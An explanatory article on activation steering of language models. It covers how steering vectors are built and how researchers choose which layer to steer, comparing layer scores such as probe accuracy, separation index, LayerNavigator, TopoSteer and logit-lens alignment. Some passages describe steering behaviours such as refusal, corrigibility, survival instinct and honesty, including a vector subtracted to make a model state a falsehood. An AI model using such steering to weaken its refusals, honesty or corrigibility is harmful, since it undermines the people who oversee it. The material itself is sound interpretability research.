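# Choosing which layers of a language model to steer, and why the choice may not transfer between datasets

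## How activation steering works and why a layer must be chosen

Activation steering changes a large language model's behaviour while it runs. A researcher adds a vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal state, and the computation continues from there, with no need to retrain the model or reword the prompt. Researchers have used it to make models more or less truthful, likely to refuse a request, or inclined to flatter the user. The method takes little compute. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) produced a vector in less than five minutes on a single GPU. Some authors also call prompt-writing "steering", but *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) restricts the word to injecting vectors without changing the model's weights. Researchers have to choose a layer only when they steer in this narrower sense.

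A language model has dozens of layers, and the vector must be added at one or more of them. Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) observe in *TopoSteer* that most research is about how to build the vector and much less is about where to add it, even though steering at a badly chosen layer can be worse than not steering at all.

### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from the ones so far. It turns each token into a vector, called an embedding. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, numbered from input to output, so L13 is the layer with index 13. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a small neural network (the multilayer perceptron, or MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model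 multiplies the final vector by an output matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts these logits into probabilities.

Training fixes the model's weights. The activations are the numbers that the model computes afresh for each text, and steering changes only those.

A layer does not replace the vector that it receives. It computes something from that vector and adds the result back in. With $h_l$ for a token's vector after layer $l$, and $F_l$ for what the layer computes,

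$$h_l = h_{l-1} + F_l(h_{l-1}).$$

(The attention part of $F_l$ also uses the vectors of earlier tokens.) The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and layers pass information to one another by adding to it and reading from it. What one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components remove information by reading it and writing its negative. This evidence is tentative because they worked mostly with toy models of two layers or fewer, but transformers of any size have the additive structure.

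Steering is possible because a vector that a researcher adds enters the residual stream just as a layer's own output does. Later layers may use the vector, be unaffected by it or cancel it.

### From contrast pairs to a concept direction

The researcher needs to know which direction to push the model's activations. This direction usually comes from a set of contrast pairs, each made of two texts that are alike except for the concept in question. Panickssery and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with answers A and B. Both texts in a pair contain the same question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other ends with the other letter. For example, one question about corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang.

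They ran the model on both texts, recorded the activation at the answer letter, subtracted one from the other and averaged over all $N$ pairs:

$$v_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_{l,i}^{+} - h_{l,i}^{-}\right).$$

The difference of means, which is the mean activation with the concept minus the mean activation without it, gives a concept direction at layer $l$. The subtraction largely cancels whatever the two texts share, such as the topic and the wording of the question, but it doesn't remove other differences between them. If the honest answer were always A, for example, the vector would partly encode "A rather than B". To avoid this, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) randomises which letter goes with which answer.

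In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) support taking the mean by finding the single vector $v$ that, when added to the negative activations, brings them closest to their positive partners, measured by the expected squared distance $\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h^{+} - h^{-} - v\rVert^2$. Setting the derivative with respect to $v$ to zero gives $v = \mathbb{E}[h^{+} - h^{-}]$, the difference of means. This theorem is about distances between activations and doesn't guarantee any particular effect on what the model writes, and the difference for an individual pair can be far from the mean. Im and Li also tested outputs on multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours with Llama 2 7B Chat, and the difference of means beat the three other ways of building a vector that they tried.

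Besides the layer, $v_l$ depends on the text that the activations come from and the rule for selecting or combining them. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) varied only these two factors, keeping the intervention fixed, and steering success changed a great deal across three models.

### Adding the vector

At run time the researcher replaces the activation at layer $l$:

$$h_l \rightarrow h_l + \alpha v_l.$$

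The multiplier $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A positive value pushes the model towards the concept, a negative value pushes it away, and zero leaves it unchanged, so $\alpha = 0$ is the natural control. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token after the user's prompt, while Tan and colleagues add it at the last token only.

Steering strengths from different papers are hard to compare because the papers measure $\alpha$ in different units. With a raw difference of means, $\alpha = 1$ moves an activation by the average gap between the two halves of a pair. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) scales the vector to length one, so $\alpha$ is the distance the activation moves. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) measured $\alpha$ in standard deviations of the activations along the direction and settled on 15.

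Steering too strongly can make the output worse. Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers degrade the text, and Li and colleagues found that their score for answers both true and informative rose and then fell as $\alpha$ increased. The formula also adds the same amount whether or not the model was already behaving as desired, which *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes as one of the method's major limitations.

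*Representation Engineering* (2023) provides a worked example using honesty. The contrast pairs come from true statements, which the model processes once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to be dishonest. The steering vector is the first principal component of the differences within these pairs (the axis along which they vary most), rather than their mean. It distinguished honest from dishonest runs in held-out examples with over 90% accuracy. When asked for a fact about the world, the model replied that Mount Everest is the highest mountain, but after the researchers subtracted the vector, it placed the highest mountain in the United States. In another run, the prompt told the model to lie, and adding the vector made it mention Everest and the Himalayas again.

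A pair of printed outputs proves that the steering effect exists but gives little evidence of how often it occurs. It can also be unclear what the vector represents. *Representation Engineering* distinguishes an honest model, which asserts what it believes, from a truthful one, which avoids asserting falsehoods. A direction built from instructions to lie and a direction built from true and false answers might both be called "honesty" and still differ.

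### Reading a layer without steering it

A probe is a simple classifier that takes the activation at one layer and predicts whether the concept is present. A typical probe computes $\mathrm{sigmoid}(\theta \cdot h_l)$, a number between 0 and 1. Researchers learn the weights $\theta$ from some of the labelled examples and report the probe's accuracy on the rest. Li and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, which they rearranged into 5,918 question-and-answer pairs marked true or false. They probed LLaMA-7B's attention heads, the parallel units inside each attention part, rather than the whole residual stream. Many heads did no better than the 50% expected by chance. The best one, in the 14th layer, reached 83.3%.

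They also report that the probes were about 40 points more accurate than the model's own answers. They tried steering because of this gap, since the information seemed to be inside the model without reaching the output.

The logit lens needs no labels or training. It takes an activation from a middle layer $l$ and multiplies it by the model's output matrix, as though $l$ were the last layer (usually after applying the model's final normalisation). This gives the tokens that the model would rank highest if it stopped there. The method works only to the extent that middle layers encode information in a form the output matrix can decode. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the lens fails to produce plausible predictions for some model families, such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and warns that different layers may represent the same feature differently.

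### Two ways of scoring the output

Researchers measure a steering effect, the change in output that the vector causes, from either the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers or the text it generates.

In the multiple-choice format, the model does not need to write anything. Tan and colleagues take the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer, while Panickssery and colleagues use the probability of the matching answer. The two measures always rank answers in the same order, but equal changes in the logit difference do not produce equal changes in probability. With two possible answers, raising the logit difference from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 50% to 73%, while raising it from 4 to 5 raises the probability only from about 98% to 99%.

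In the free-text format, the model writes an answer and a judge grades it. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers from 1 to 10. They acknowledge that such ratings can change with the wording of the grading prompt. For TruthfulQA, Li and colleagues used two fine-tuned models as judges, one for truth and one for informativeness. They multiplied the two scores because a model that always replies "I have no comment" never says anything false but gives no information.

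The formats can disagree about the same intervention. When Li and colleagues built their vectors from 5% of the questions, the free-text score of LLaMA-7B rose from 30.5% to 43.5%, while its multiple-choice accuracy went from 25.7% to 25.9%. Anyone looking only at multiple choice would have concluded that steering did almost nothing. (With more data for the vectors, multiple-choice accuracy reached 28.8%.)

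### What changes from layer to layer

Let $f_l$ be all the computation after layer $l$. The steered output is $f_l(h_l + \alpha v_l)$. Steering at a different layer changes $f_l$, $h_l$ and $v_l$, but not $\alpha$.

The steering vector differs between layers because each layer represents the text differently. In Llama 2 7B Chat, for example, Panickssery and colleagues saw the refusal pairs separate visibly at layer 10 but not at layer 9. Vectors from neighbouring layers are similar, and they become less similar as the layers get further apart. The same $\alpha$ may not steer equally strongly at every layer, since the norm of the residual stream generally grows through the network. Panickssery and colleagues used one multiplier when comparing layers and acknowledge that this could have biased which layer came out best.

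The choice of layer also determines how much computation follows the added vector. After the last layer only the output matrix remains, so a vector added there can only raise or lower the logits of particular tokens. A vector added near the input passes through nearly the whole network, and many later layers can use it or overwrite it. Middle layers are the usual compromise. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) argues that the remaining layers can then work the signal into a coherent representation, and *From Behavior to Mechanism* picks L40 partly because half the network comes after it. These are sensible reasons to choose a region of the network, but they don't identify a specific layer. The effect of a fixed vector also depends on the activation it is added to, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes.

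The direct way to choose a layer is a layer sweep, which means steering at every layer in turn and measuring each effect. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) does this for models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. With 32 layers, five strengths and 50 test questions, a sweep for a single behaviour requires 8,000 steered answers, and in the free-text format a judge must grade every one. A researcher can instead rank the layers without steering, because one pass over the contrast pairs gives the activations at every layer, and a score such as probe accuracy can be computed from those. *From Behavior to Mechanism* also used this method, and its chosen layer, L40, is in the middle of a range of layers with similarly high probe accuracy.

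The shortcut of choosing layers by how easily a concept can be read there is sound only if steering also works at those layers. It conflates three questions: whether the concept is readable at a layer, whether adding the vector there changes the output as intended, and whether both answers hold on other data.

Probes and other layer scores indicate how well a concept can be read from a layer's activations, and the layer where a probe does best is the probe-best layer. Only an intervention can find the steer-best layer, where adding the vector has the largest intended effect. *Representation Engineering* also distinguishes correlation from manipulation. It tested several directions for utility (how pleasant a situation is), and the one from logistic regression, a standard kind of probe, classified examples most accurately but hardly changed the model's behaviour. This is one concept in one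 model of 13 billion parameters, but it shows that a direction's accuracy in classifying examples does not guarantee that it can steer the model.

Li and colleagues ran an early test of whether steering choices transfer between datasets. They selected heads, directions and a strength on TruthfulQA, then applied them unchanged to three other benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. The gains are modest, all three tests used multiple-choice scoring, and Li and colleagues suspect that MMLU accuracy improved because its questions resemble TruthfulQA's. Because the test transferred the heads, directions and strength together, a failure would not have shown which one caused it. To test whether the layer itself transfers, a researcher has to keep the layer, rebuild the vector from the new data, and check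 whether another layer would now work better.

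## How layers are scored by how well they track a concept

Researchers can rank layers without steering the model by using scores that measure different properties of the activations, and some of these scores can rank the same layers in opposite orders.

### Probe accuracy

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li and colleagues ranked attention heads by how accurate each head's probe was on held-out examples, then steered only the top-ranked heads. Each head belongs to a layer, so choosing heads also determines which layers are steered.

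Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) still use this ranking in *IDEEA*. They kept half of the TruthfulQA questions for testing, trained the probes on 80% of the other half, and ranked the heads by accuracy on the remaining 20%. In Llama 2 7B, most heads scored close to the 50% expected by chance, and the accurate ones were mainly in the middle layers. Training and validation accuracy agreed closely, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that probe accuracy is a reliable guide for choosing heads. The agreement shows that the probes had not just memorised their training examples, but it doesn't show whether steering those heads works.

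IDEEA introduces a new way to choose the steering direction. It clusters each head's activations, pairs the clusters that have the concept with those that lack it, and picks one of the resulting directions for each input. Wang and colleagues compared it with Inference-Time Intervention on six models, using Li and colleagues' score, which multiplies truthfulness by informativeness. Compared with no steering, Inference-Time Intervention raised the score on four models and lowered it on two, from 0.567 to 0.509 on Llama 2 7B and from 0.689 to 0.681 on Llama 3 8B. On those two models, the IDEEA variant with the highest average gain scored 0.785 and 0.815.

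Both methods ranked the heads with the same probes (although each tuned how many heads to use), so the ranking cannot explain why one succeeded where the other failed. The other baselines were different steering methods, and none kept the directions fixed while changing only how the heads were chosen. It's therefore unclear how much of any gain came from choosing heads by probe accuracy.

### The separation index and correlation

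When a concept is easy to read, probes at many layers come close to 100% accuracy, and accuracy no longer ranks those layers. Two other measures still can. Both start by projecting every activation onto the concept direction, which gives one number per example. Let $D$ be the gap between the mean for examples with the concept and the mean for examples without it. Let $s$ be the spread within each class, meaning the square root of the average of the two variances. The separation index is the gap measured in units of the spread:

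$$d' = \frac{D}{s}.$$

The other measure is the Pearson correlation $r$ between the projection and the label, where the label is $+1$ for examples with the concept and $-1$ for the rest. It looks like a separate piece of evidence, but it follows from $d'$. Suppose that each class contains half the examples. The labels then have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The two class means lie $D/2$ above and $D/2$ below the overall mean, so the covariance between projection and label is $D/2$. The total variance of the projections is the variance within the classes plus the variance between their means, $s^2 + D^2/4$. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

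$$r = \frac{D/2}{\sqrt{s^2 + D^2/4}} = \frac{D}{\sqrt{D^2 + 4s^2}} = \frac{d'}{\sqrt{d'^2 + 4}}.$$

A $d'$ of 2 therefore corresponds to $r = 0.71$, a $d'$ of 4 to $r = 0.89$ and a $d'$ of 10 to $r = 0.98$. Because $r$ rises whenever $d'$ does, the two scores rank the layers in the same order if a researcher computes both from the same examples and the same direction, so reporting both adds nothing.

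$d'$ and $r$ behave differently when the classes are unequal. The 4 in the formula becomes $1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the share of examples that have the concept. If only one example in ten has the concept, a $d'$ of 2 gives an $r$ of 0.51. A correlation from a balanced dataset is therefore not comparable with one from an unbalanced dataset.

Probe accuracy is related too. If the projections in each class follow a bell curve with the same spread, a cut-off halfway between the means classifies 84% of examples correctly at $d' = 2$ and 98% at $d' = 4$. Above that, accuracy has almost nowhere left to go while $d'$ can keep rising. (A trained probe may beat these figures, since it can use a direction other than the difference of means.)

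Both $d'$ and $r$ are computed only from activations at layer $l$, so they don't measure whether later layers use the direction. If someone replaced every later layer with different weights, $d'$ and $r$ at layer $l$ would stay the same, but the steering effect could disappear or reverse. Both scores are also somewhat inflated when the same examples are used to compute the direction and the score, because even randomly labeled groups would show some gap along their difference of means.

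### How well the separation index finds good layers

*Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether $d'$ can be used to choose a good layer to steer. Joschka Braun and colleagues had already used $d'$ to predict which datasets would steer well at one fixed layer. Hundia and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B on five behaviours: sycophancy, survival instinct, myopic reward (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later), hallucination and corrigibility.

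For every model and behaviour they swept 22 layers, L10 to L31, at five strengths, which took 110 steered runs. They then asked how much of the best layer's gain a researcher would have obtained by steering only at the layer with the highest $d'$, which takes five runs:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{score at chosen layer} - \text{unsteered score}}{\text{score at best layer} - \text{unsteered score}}.$$

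They also tried the three layers with the highest $d'$ and kept the one that did best on validation examples. This is a small layer sweep, since the final choice depends on steering results.

Hundia and colleagues ran the test in a multiple-choice format and in free text. For free text, the model itself wrote both halves of each contrast pair, one when instructed to show the behaviour and the other when instructed to show its opposite. They built the vectors in three ways: by averaging over all the response tokens ("mean-pooled"), from the last prompt token before the response ("prompt-only"), or from the last response token. GPT-4o-mini graded the steered answers, and they excluded any combination of layer and strength that produced too much broken text.

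| Format and vector | Median recovery, top layer by $d'$ | Median recovery, best of top three |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 83% | 97% |
| Free text, mean-pooled | 89% | 100% |
| Free text, prompt-only | 80% | 99% |
| Free text, last token | 33% | 90% |

The mean-pooled results are good for a score that requires no steering, but taking the activations from the last token instead makes the results much weaker. For hallucination in Gemma, steering at the top-ranked layer left the behaviour score at 0.24, the same as without steering, while the best layer reached 0.74. In Qwen, even the top three layers fell far short on three behaviours, including corrigibility, where they reached 0.60 against 0.93 at the best layer.

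The median also hides the main exception among the mean-pooled vectors, survival instinct. In Llama, steering raised the score from 0.23 to 0.50 at the best of the top three layers and to 0.76 at the best layer overall. In Qwen, hardly any layer helped, and steering at the top layer lowered the score from 0.39 to 0.35. The behaviour can still be steered with prompt-only vectors, which raised the score to 0.99 in both models at the best layer.

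A large $d'$ does not guarantee that the layer with the highest $d'$ is a good one to steer. In the multiple-choice format, hallucination had one of the highest peak values of $d'$, roughly 5 to 10, while survival instinct peaked between about 1.7 and 2.5. Yet steering at that layer recovered only 63%, 27% and 53% of the possible gain for hallucination in the three models, against 75%, 100% and 100% for survival instinct. A high peak shows that some layer separates the examples well, but $d'$ is useful for choosing a layer only if it rises and falls with the steering effect across layers.

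Hundia and colleagues compare their chosen layers with the unsteered model and with the full sweep, but not with a random layer or a fixed middle layer. Their range already excludes the earliest layers, where steering tends to work less well. If most of the remaining layers steer nearly as well as the best, a random choice would also have a high recovery. The test sets are small, with 50 examples for multiple choice and 32 for free text, so one question changes multiple-choice accuracy by 0.02.

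### Agreement between contrast pairs

The separation index ignores which examples are paired. Suppose one pair has projections of 0 without the concept and 2 with it, and another has projections of 10 and 12. Adding the concept raises the projection by 2 in both pairs, so the steering vector describes both perfectly. But the class means are 5 and 7 and the spread within each class is 5, so $d'$ is only 0.4. The large spread comes from something the two members of a pair share, such as their topic, which the subtraction that produces the steering vector removes.

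Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, use a score that avoids this problem. (Rank-1 steering is their term for steering with a single vector.) They take the difference $\delta_i$ between the two activations in each pair and average the cosine similarity over every two differences:

$$A_l = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(\delta_i, \delta_j).$$

The score is 1 if all the differences point the same way and about 0 if their directions are unrelated. For each concept, GPT-5 wrote five pairs of opposing instructions and 100 questions, which gave 500 differences at each layer. The score uses activations at the last token of the prompt, but the steering vectors use activations averaged over the response, because vectors built that way steered better.

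Robertson and colleagues tested every fifth layer and found that layers with high alignment were more likely to produce strong steering. They then used the score to narrow an optimiser's search for a good combination of layer and steering strength. The optimiser had 50 trials and used the results of earlier trials to choose each new one. Restricting it to the 15 best-aligned layers cut the trials needed to reach 95% of the best result by an average of 39.8% across three model families.

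That figure partly reflects the smaller search, which would be shorter even if the chosen layers were no better than average. Robertson and colleagues also measure the 95% against the best result found within the same run, so a run that never finds an excellent layer has an easier target. They report that the restriction largely preserved the best result, which makes this less of a concern. Their evidence supports using alignment to shortlist layers, but they still rely on steering to choose the best one.

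Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, combine separation with agreement. They wanted to steer several layers at once, where a sweep quickly becomes impractical: there are 4,960 ways to choose three layers out of 32. Their score is the sum of a discriminability term and a consistency term. Nguyen and colleagues write out the discriminability term as the variance between the class means divided by the total variance, both along the steering direction. For balanced classes, in the notation used above, that is

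$$\frac{D^2/4}{s^2 + D^2/4} = r^2.$$

The consistency term $c_l$ is the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the steering vector. LayerNavigator therefore ranks layers by

$$S_l = r_l^2 + c_l.$$

The consistency term is closely related to Robertson and colleagues' alignment score. If there are many differences and all have the same length, $A_l$ is approximately $c_l^2$, so the two would rank layers alike when measured at the same token. The first term ranks layers in the same order as $d'$ if both use the same activations. Nguyen and colleagues' version doesn't quite meet this condition because it first standardises every coordinate of the activations, which can change the ranking.

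Sun and colleagues report better alignment than existing strategies with negligible extra computation. Nguyen and colleagues, who propose a rival score, also tested $d'$ and included a random baseline, which the original work on $d'$ lacked. They used Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion. They took six tasks from a dataset of yes-or-no questions about personality and attitudes, and measured the probability of the answer that matched the target trait. They steered one, two or three layers at a fixed strength of 1, giving 15 comparisons across the five models.

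LayerNavigator beat random layers in 13 of the 15 comparisons, and its average advantage across all 15 was 1.4 percentage points. The discriminability term alone beat random layers in only five. This weakens the case for $d'$, although the experiments differ in ways that could matter. Hundia and colleagues tuned the strength separately at each layer, which avoids the bias that a single fixed strength can introduce.

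### TopoSteer's objection to LayerNavigator

Nguyen and colleagues argue that both terms of LayerNavigator are incomplete. Neither measures how widely the pairs' differences are scattered. The discriminability term depends on the class means and the spread within each class, but not on how the examples are paired, as the example with projections of 0, 2, 10 and 12 shows. The consistency term depends on the pairing, but uses only the directions of the differences, so doubling the length of one pair's difference doesn't change its cosine with a given steering vector.

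Their alternative, TopoSteer, standardises the coordinates and treats each pair's difference as a point in activation space. It joins the points with the shortest possible network of straight lines between them, called a minimum spanning tree, and adds up their lengths. The layer with the longest tree scores highest.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that this can reverse LayerNavigator's ranking by discriminability. Take a layer, keep the class means where they are and multiply every example's deviation from its class mean by $\sigma$. With the standardisation held fixed, the length of the tree grows in proportion to $\sigma$, while the discriminability term falls:

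$$r^2(\sigma) = \frac{B}{B + \sigma^2 W},$$

where $B$ and $W$ are the original between-class and within-class variation. The proof is sound, but it only shows that the two scores can disagree. Which of them finds better layers is an empirical question.

A longer tree may also not be a good sign. Moving every point by the same amount doesn't change the distances between them, so the average difference, which is the steering vector, doesn't affect the tree length. Separation affects the score only through the standardisation, where more separation lowers the score. In the example with two pairs, both differences are identical, so a single vector fits them perfectly, yet the tree has a length of zero.

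The averages below come from Nguyen and colleagues' published results for steering all the chosen layers at once. Each is the average probability of the matching answer, in per cent, across all six tasks and all three layer counts.

| Layers chosen by | All five models | Without Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 75.3 | 78.1 |
| Random choice | 77.5 | 81.2 |
| Discriminability term alone | 77.1 | 81.6 |
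| LayerNavigator | 78.8 | 82.3 |
| TopoSteer | 78.9 | 83.1 |
| TopoSteer, unit-length differences | 81.5 | 82.8 |

Nguyen and colleagues state that TopoSteer beats LayerNavigator in 10 of the 15 comparisons, ties one and loses four. Those counts match the last row of the table, which reports a variant that rescales every difference to length one before building the tree. The main version wins seven, ties one and loses seven. When Nguyen and colleagues added layers one at a time and recomputed the scores after each, the main version won four of the ten comparisons with two or three layers and lost six.

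This undercuts their explanation. They fault the consistency term for discarding the lengths of the differences, yet the variant with the better record discards them too. What remains is the scatter of the directions. Two vectors of length one whose cosine similarity is $c$ lie $\sqrt{2-2c}$ apart, so the tree tends to be longer where the pairs disagree about the direction. The unit-length variant therefore tends to prefer layers that Robertson and colleagues would rule out. (The match isn't exact, because the tree uses only the shortest links between points.)

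Most of the variant's lead also comes from one model, Qwen2.5 3B. On conscientiousness, LayerNavigator steered L21 to L23 of that model and reached 51.6%, while the unit-length variant steered L33 to L35, at the end of the network, and reached 84.9%. The choice of layer score can therefore matter a great deal, but all these tests grade a yes-or-no answer, and a vector added that late can do little more than change individual token scores. A test on free text would show whether the model's behaviour had changed more broadly.

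Nguyen and colleagues also argue that a quirk of the answer format can influence a layer's score. The matching answer is "yes" for some questions and "no" for others, so each pair's difference contains either "yes minus no" or the reverse. These parts cancel in the steering vector but split the differences into two clusters. When Nguyen and colleagues removed this yes/no axis and recomputed both scores, TopoSteer's top five layers stayed the same on the task they illustrate. LayerNavigator's ranking moved towards TopoSteer's on one task and away from it on others. These results support their criticism but don't establish that either ranking leads to better steering.

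W2S-Multi, a method that learns to choose layers from the results of actual steering, averaged 81.3%, compared with 78.9% for the main version of TopoSteer, but took 15.9 minutes instead of 8.4. Part of its 2.4-point advantage may come from choosing different layers for different prompts rather than from using steering results.

### Correlation with success on a task

*CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) correlates activations with whether the model's answer is correct, rather than with a concept label as $r$ does above. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. For each feature at each layer, it computes the Pearson correlation between the feature's activity while the model writes an answer and whether that answer is correct. The steering vector is the feature's direction multiplied by its average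 activity on correct answers.

A feature can correlate with success without representing the target concept. For example, it might be active on easy questions or when the answer is in the right format. Many of the features selected for multiple-choice tasks relate to structured output. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that some features accompany success without causing it, and they use correlation only to find candidates.

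The results also depend on which of the scored features are used for steering. Cho and colleagues tested steering with the single most correlated feature in the whole network, with the most correlated feature in every layer, and with only those per-layer features that improve results when steered. On Gemma 2 2B, the single top feature left refusals of harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety benchmark, at 46.6%, while one feature per layer raised them to 73.8%. Steering with one feature per layer also raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 52.2% to 55.5%. Cho and colleagues ran controls with shuffled labels and random features, and concluded that selecting features by correlation produced the gains.

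On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, the same variant cut accuracy from 54.4% to 40.3%, with a standard deviation of 24 points across three random seeds. When it used only features that passed the steering test, accuracy fell only to 53.1%. In Llama 3.1 8B, 27 of 31 features passed that test for HarmBench, but only 5 of 31 did for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Across the five benchmarks with reported counts for that model, 87 of 155 passed. Some of the rejected features may have had real effects too small to detect. Even so, the feature with the highest correlation in its layer was often not useful for steering.

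### Whether scoring and evaluation share a source

Most of the evidence for layer scores comes from scoring and evaluating on the same dataset, where the examples share wording, format and topics. A good result in this setting shows that the score finds useful layers for that dataset, but not whether it would do so for another.

| Score and task | Data for scoring | Data for evaluation | Same source? |
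|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy, truthfulness (IDEEA) | Half of TruthfulQA | The other half | Yes |
| Probe accuracy, political leaning (IDEEA) | TwinViews statements | Held-out statements | Yes |
| Probe accuracy, toxicity (IDEEA) | Replies from PKU-SafeRLHF | Malicious prompts from TET | No |
| Probe accuracy, social behaviour (IDEEA) | Synthetic text | Choices in a dictator game | No |
| Separation index $d'$ | Training split for each behaviour | Test split for the same behaviour | Yes |
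| Pairwise alignment | Questions written by GPT-5 | Other questions written by GPT-5 | Same writer |
| LayerNavigator and TopoSteer, compared by Nguyen and colleagues | About 700 pairs from a persona dataset | 100 held-out examples from it | Yes |
| CorrSteer, main results | Each benchmark | The same benchmark | Yes |

The two exceptions in *IDEEA* are encouraging but limited. On Llama 3 8B, *IDEEA* used PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of safe and unsafe replies, to find attention heads and directions, then applied them to prompts from TET, which people wrote to provoke toxic answers. The share of safe responses rose from 74.0% to 79.1% with Inference-Time Intervention and to 84.7% with the better IDEEA variant. In the dictator game, where a player decides how to divide money with a stranger, vectors from synthetic text raised the measured aversion to unequal splits from 0.085 to 0.567 with Inference-Time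 Intervention.

Neither test was entirely free of the new data. In the toxicity test, Wang and colleagues tuned the number of heads and the steering strength on four-fifths of the evaluation examples in each round and scored the remaining fifth. In the dictator game they had no held-out split. And because they did not rank the heads again using the new data, the tests show that the old choice worked but not how close it came to the best one. (Truth probes can also fail on new data, which is a separate problem from a poor choice of heads.)

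Cho and colleagues also tested features selected on one benchmark on a different one. Features selected on MMLU raised Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 14.0% to 19.7%, while features selected on MMLU-Pro itself raised it to 17.6%. Both benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, so some of the selected features may help with the format. Features selected on ambiguous questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro to 11.0%. Like Li and colleagues, they did not transfer the choice of layer separately, so neither result can be attributed to the layer alone.

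## Why a layer that represents a concept may not change the output

Layer scores such as probe accuracy and $d'$ take no account of what the rest of the network does with an added vector. For a small push, one formula covers most of what can go wrong. Suppose the model is choosing between tokens $a$ and $b$, whose logits come from the rows $u_a$ and $u_b$ of the output matrix. Let $J_l$ be the matrix that turns a small change at layer $l$ into the resulting change just before the output matrix. Adding $\alpha v_l$ then changes the logit of $a$ minus the logit of $b$ by about

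$$\Delta \approx \alpha\,(u_a - u_b)^\top J_l\, v_l.$$

$\Delta$ can be close to zero even at a layer where the concept is easy to read. The vector may reach the output in a direction that favours neither token, or later layers may cancel it, leaving $J_l v_l$ tiny. Even a large $\Delta$ won't change the model's top choice if $b$ already leads by more than $\Delta$.

### Directions that the output does not read

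For example, an activation might have two coordinates. The first is $+1$ when the concept is present and $-1$ when it is absent, but the output matrix uses only the second. A probe on the first coordinate is always right, but adding to that coordinate doesn't change the output at any strength unless a later layer copies the first coordinate into the second.

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, scores layers by how well they line up with the output. The score takes prompts whose correct answer is a single token, applies the logit lens at layer $l$, and counts how often the correct token comes out on top:

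$$A_{\text{lin}}(l) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_{w}\,\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l^{(i)})\big)_w = t_i\right].$$

Here $W_U$ is the output matrix, $\mathrm{Norm}$ is the model's final normalisation, $w$ runs over the vocabulary and $t_i$ is the correct token for prompt $i$. A random guess would almost never be correct, because the vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens.

The main experiments used Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers (L0 to L25). The prompts came from five families: arithmetic, geography, sequences such as the days of the week, word changes such as opposites and plurals, and analogies. For each family, Billa picked one answer, such as "9" or "November". The steering vector was the difference between the mean activations on prompts with that answer and on the rest. Billa added it to the other prompts' activations and measured how much the probability of the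 chosen answer rose.

The logit-lens score was zero from L0 to L15 in every family and rose steeply between L18 and L24. Across the 26 layers, its rank correlation with the steering effect ranged from 0.72 to 0.87 by family and was 0.777 with all families pooled. Both the score and the steering effect rise towards the end of the network, so depth alone could produce much of this correlation. After controlling for layer number, the pooled correlation was 0.507, and the correlation for geography was 0.372 and no longer statistically significant. The controlled figures are Pearson rather than rank correlations, so the fall from 0.777 to 0.507 does not measure exactly how much depth explains. The control also removes only a linear trend with depth, whereas the score stays flat for most of the network and then rises steeply.

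A cruder rule for picking the layer works nearly as well. Billa's figures below give the rise in the chosen answer's probability under different rules.

| Prompt family | Best layer | Top logit-lens score, L25 excluded | Always L24 | Probe-best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Word changes | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | not reported |
| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | not reported |
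| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

Always steering at L24 matches the logit-lens score in three families and does slightly worse in the other two. The results for word changes and analogies come from very few prompts, since only four word-change prompts and three analogy prompts had the chosen answer.

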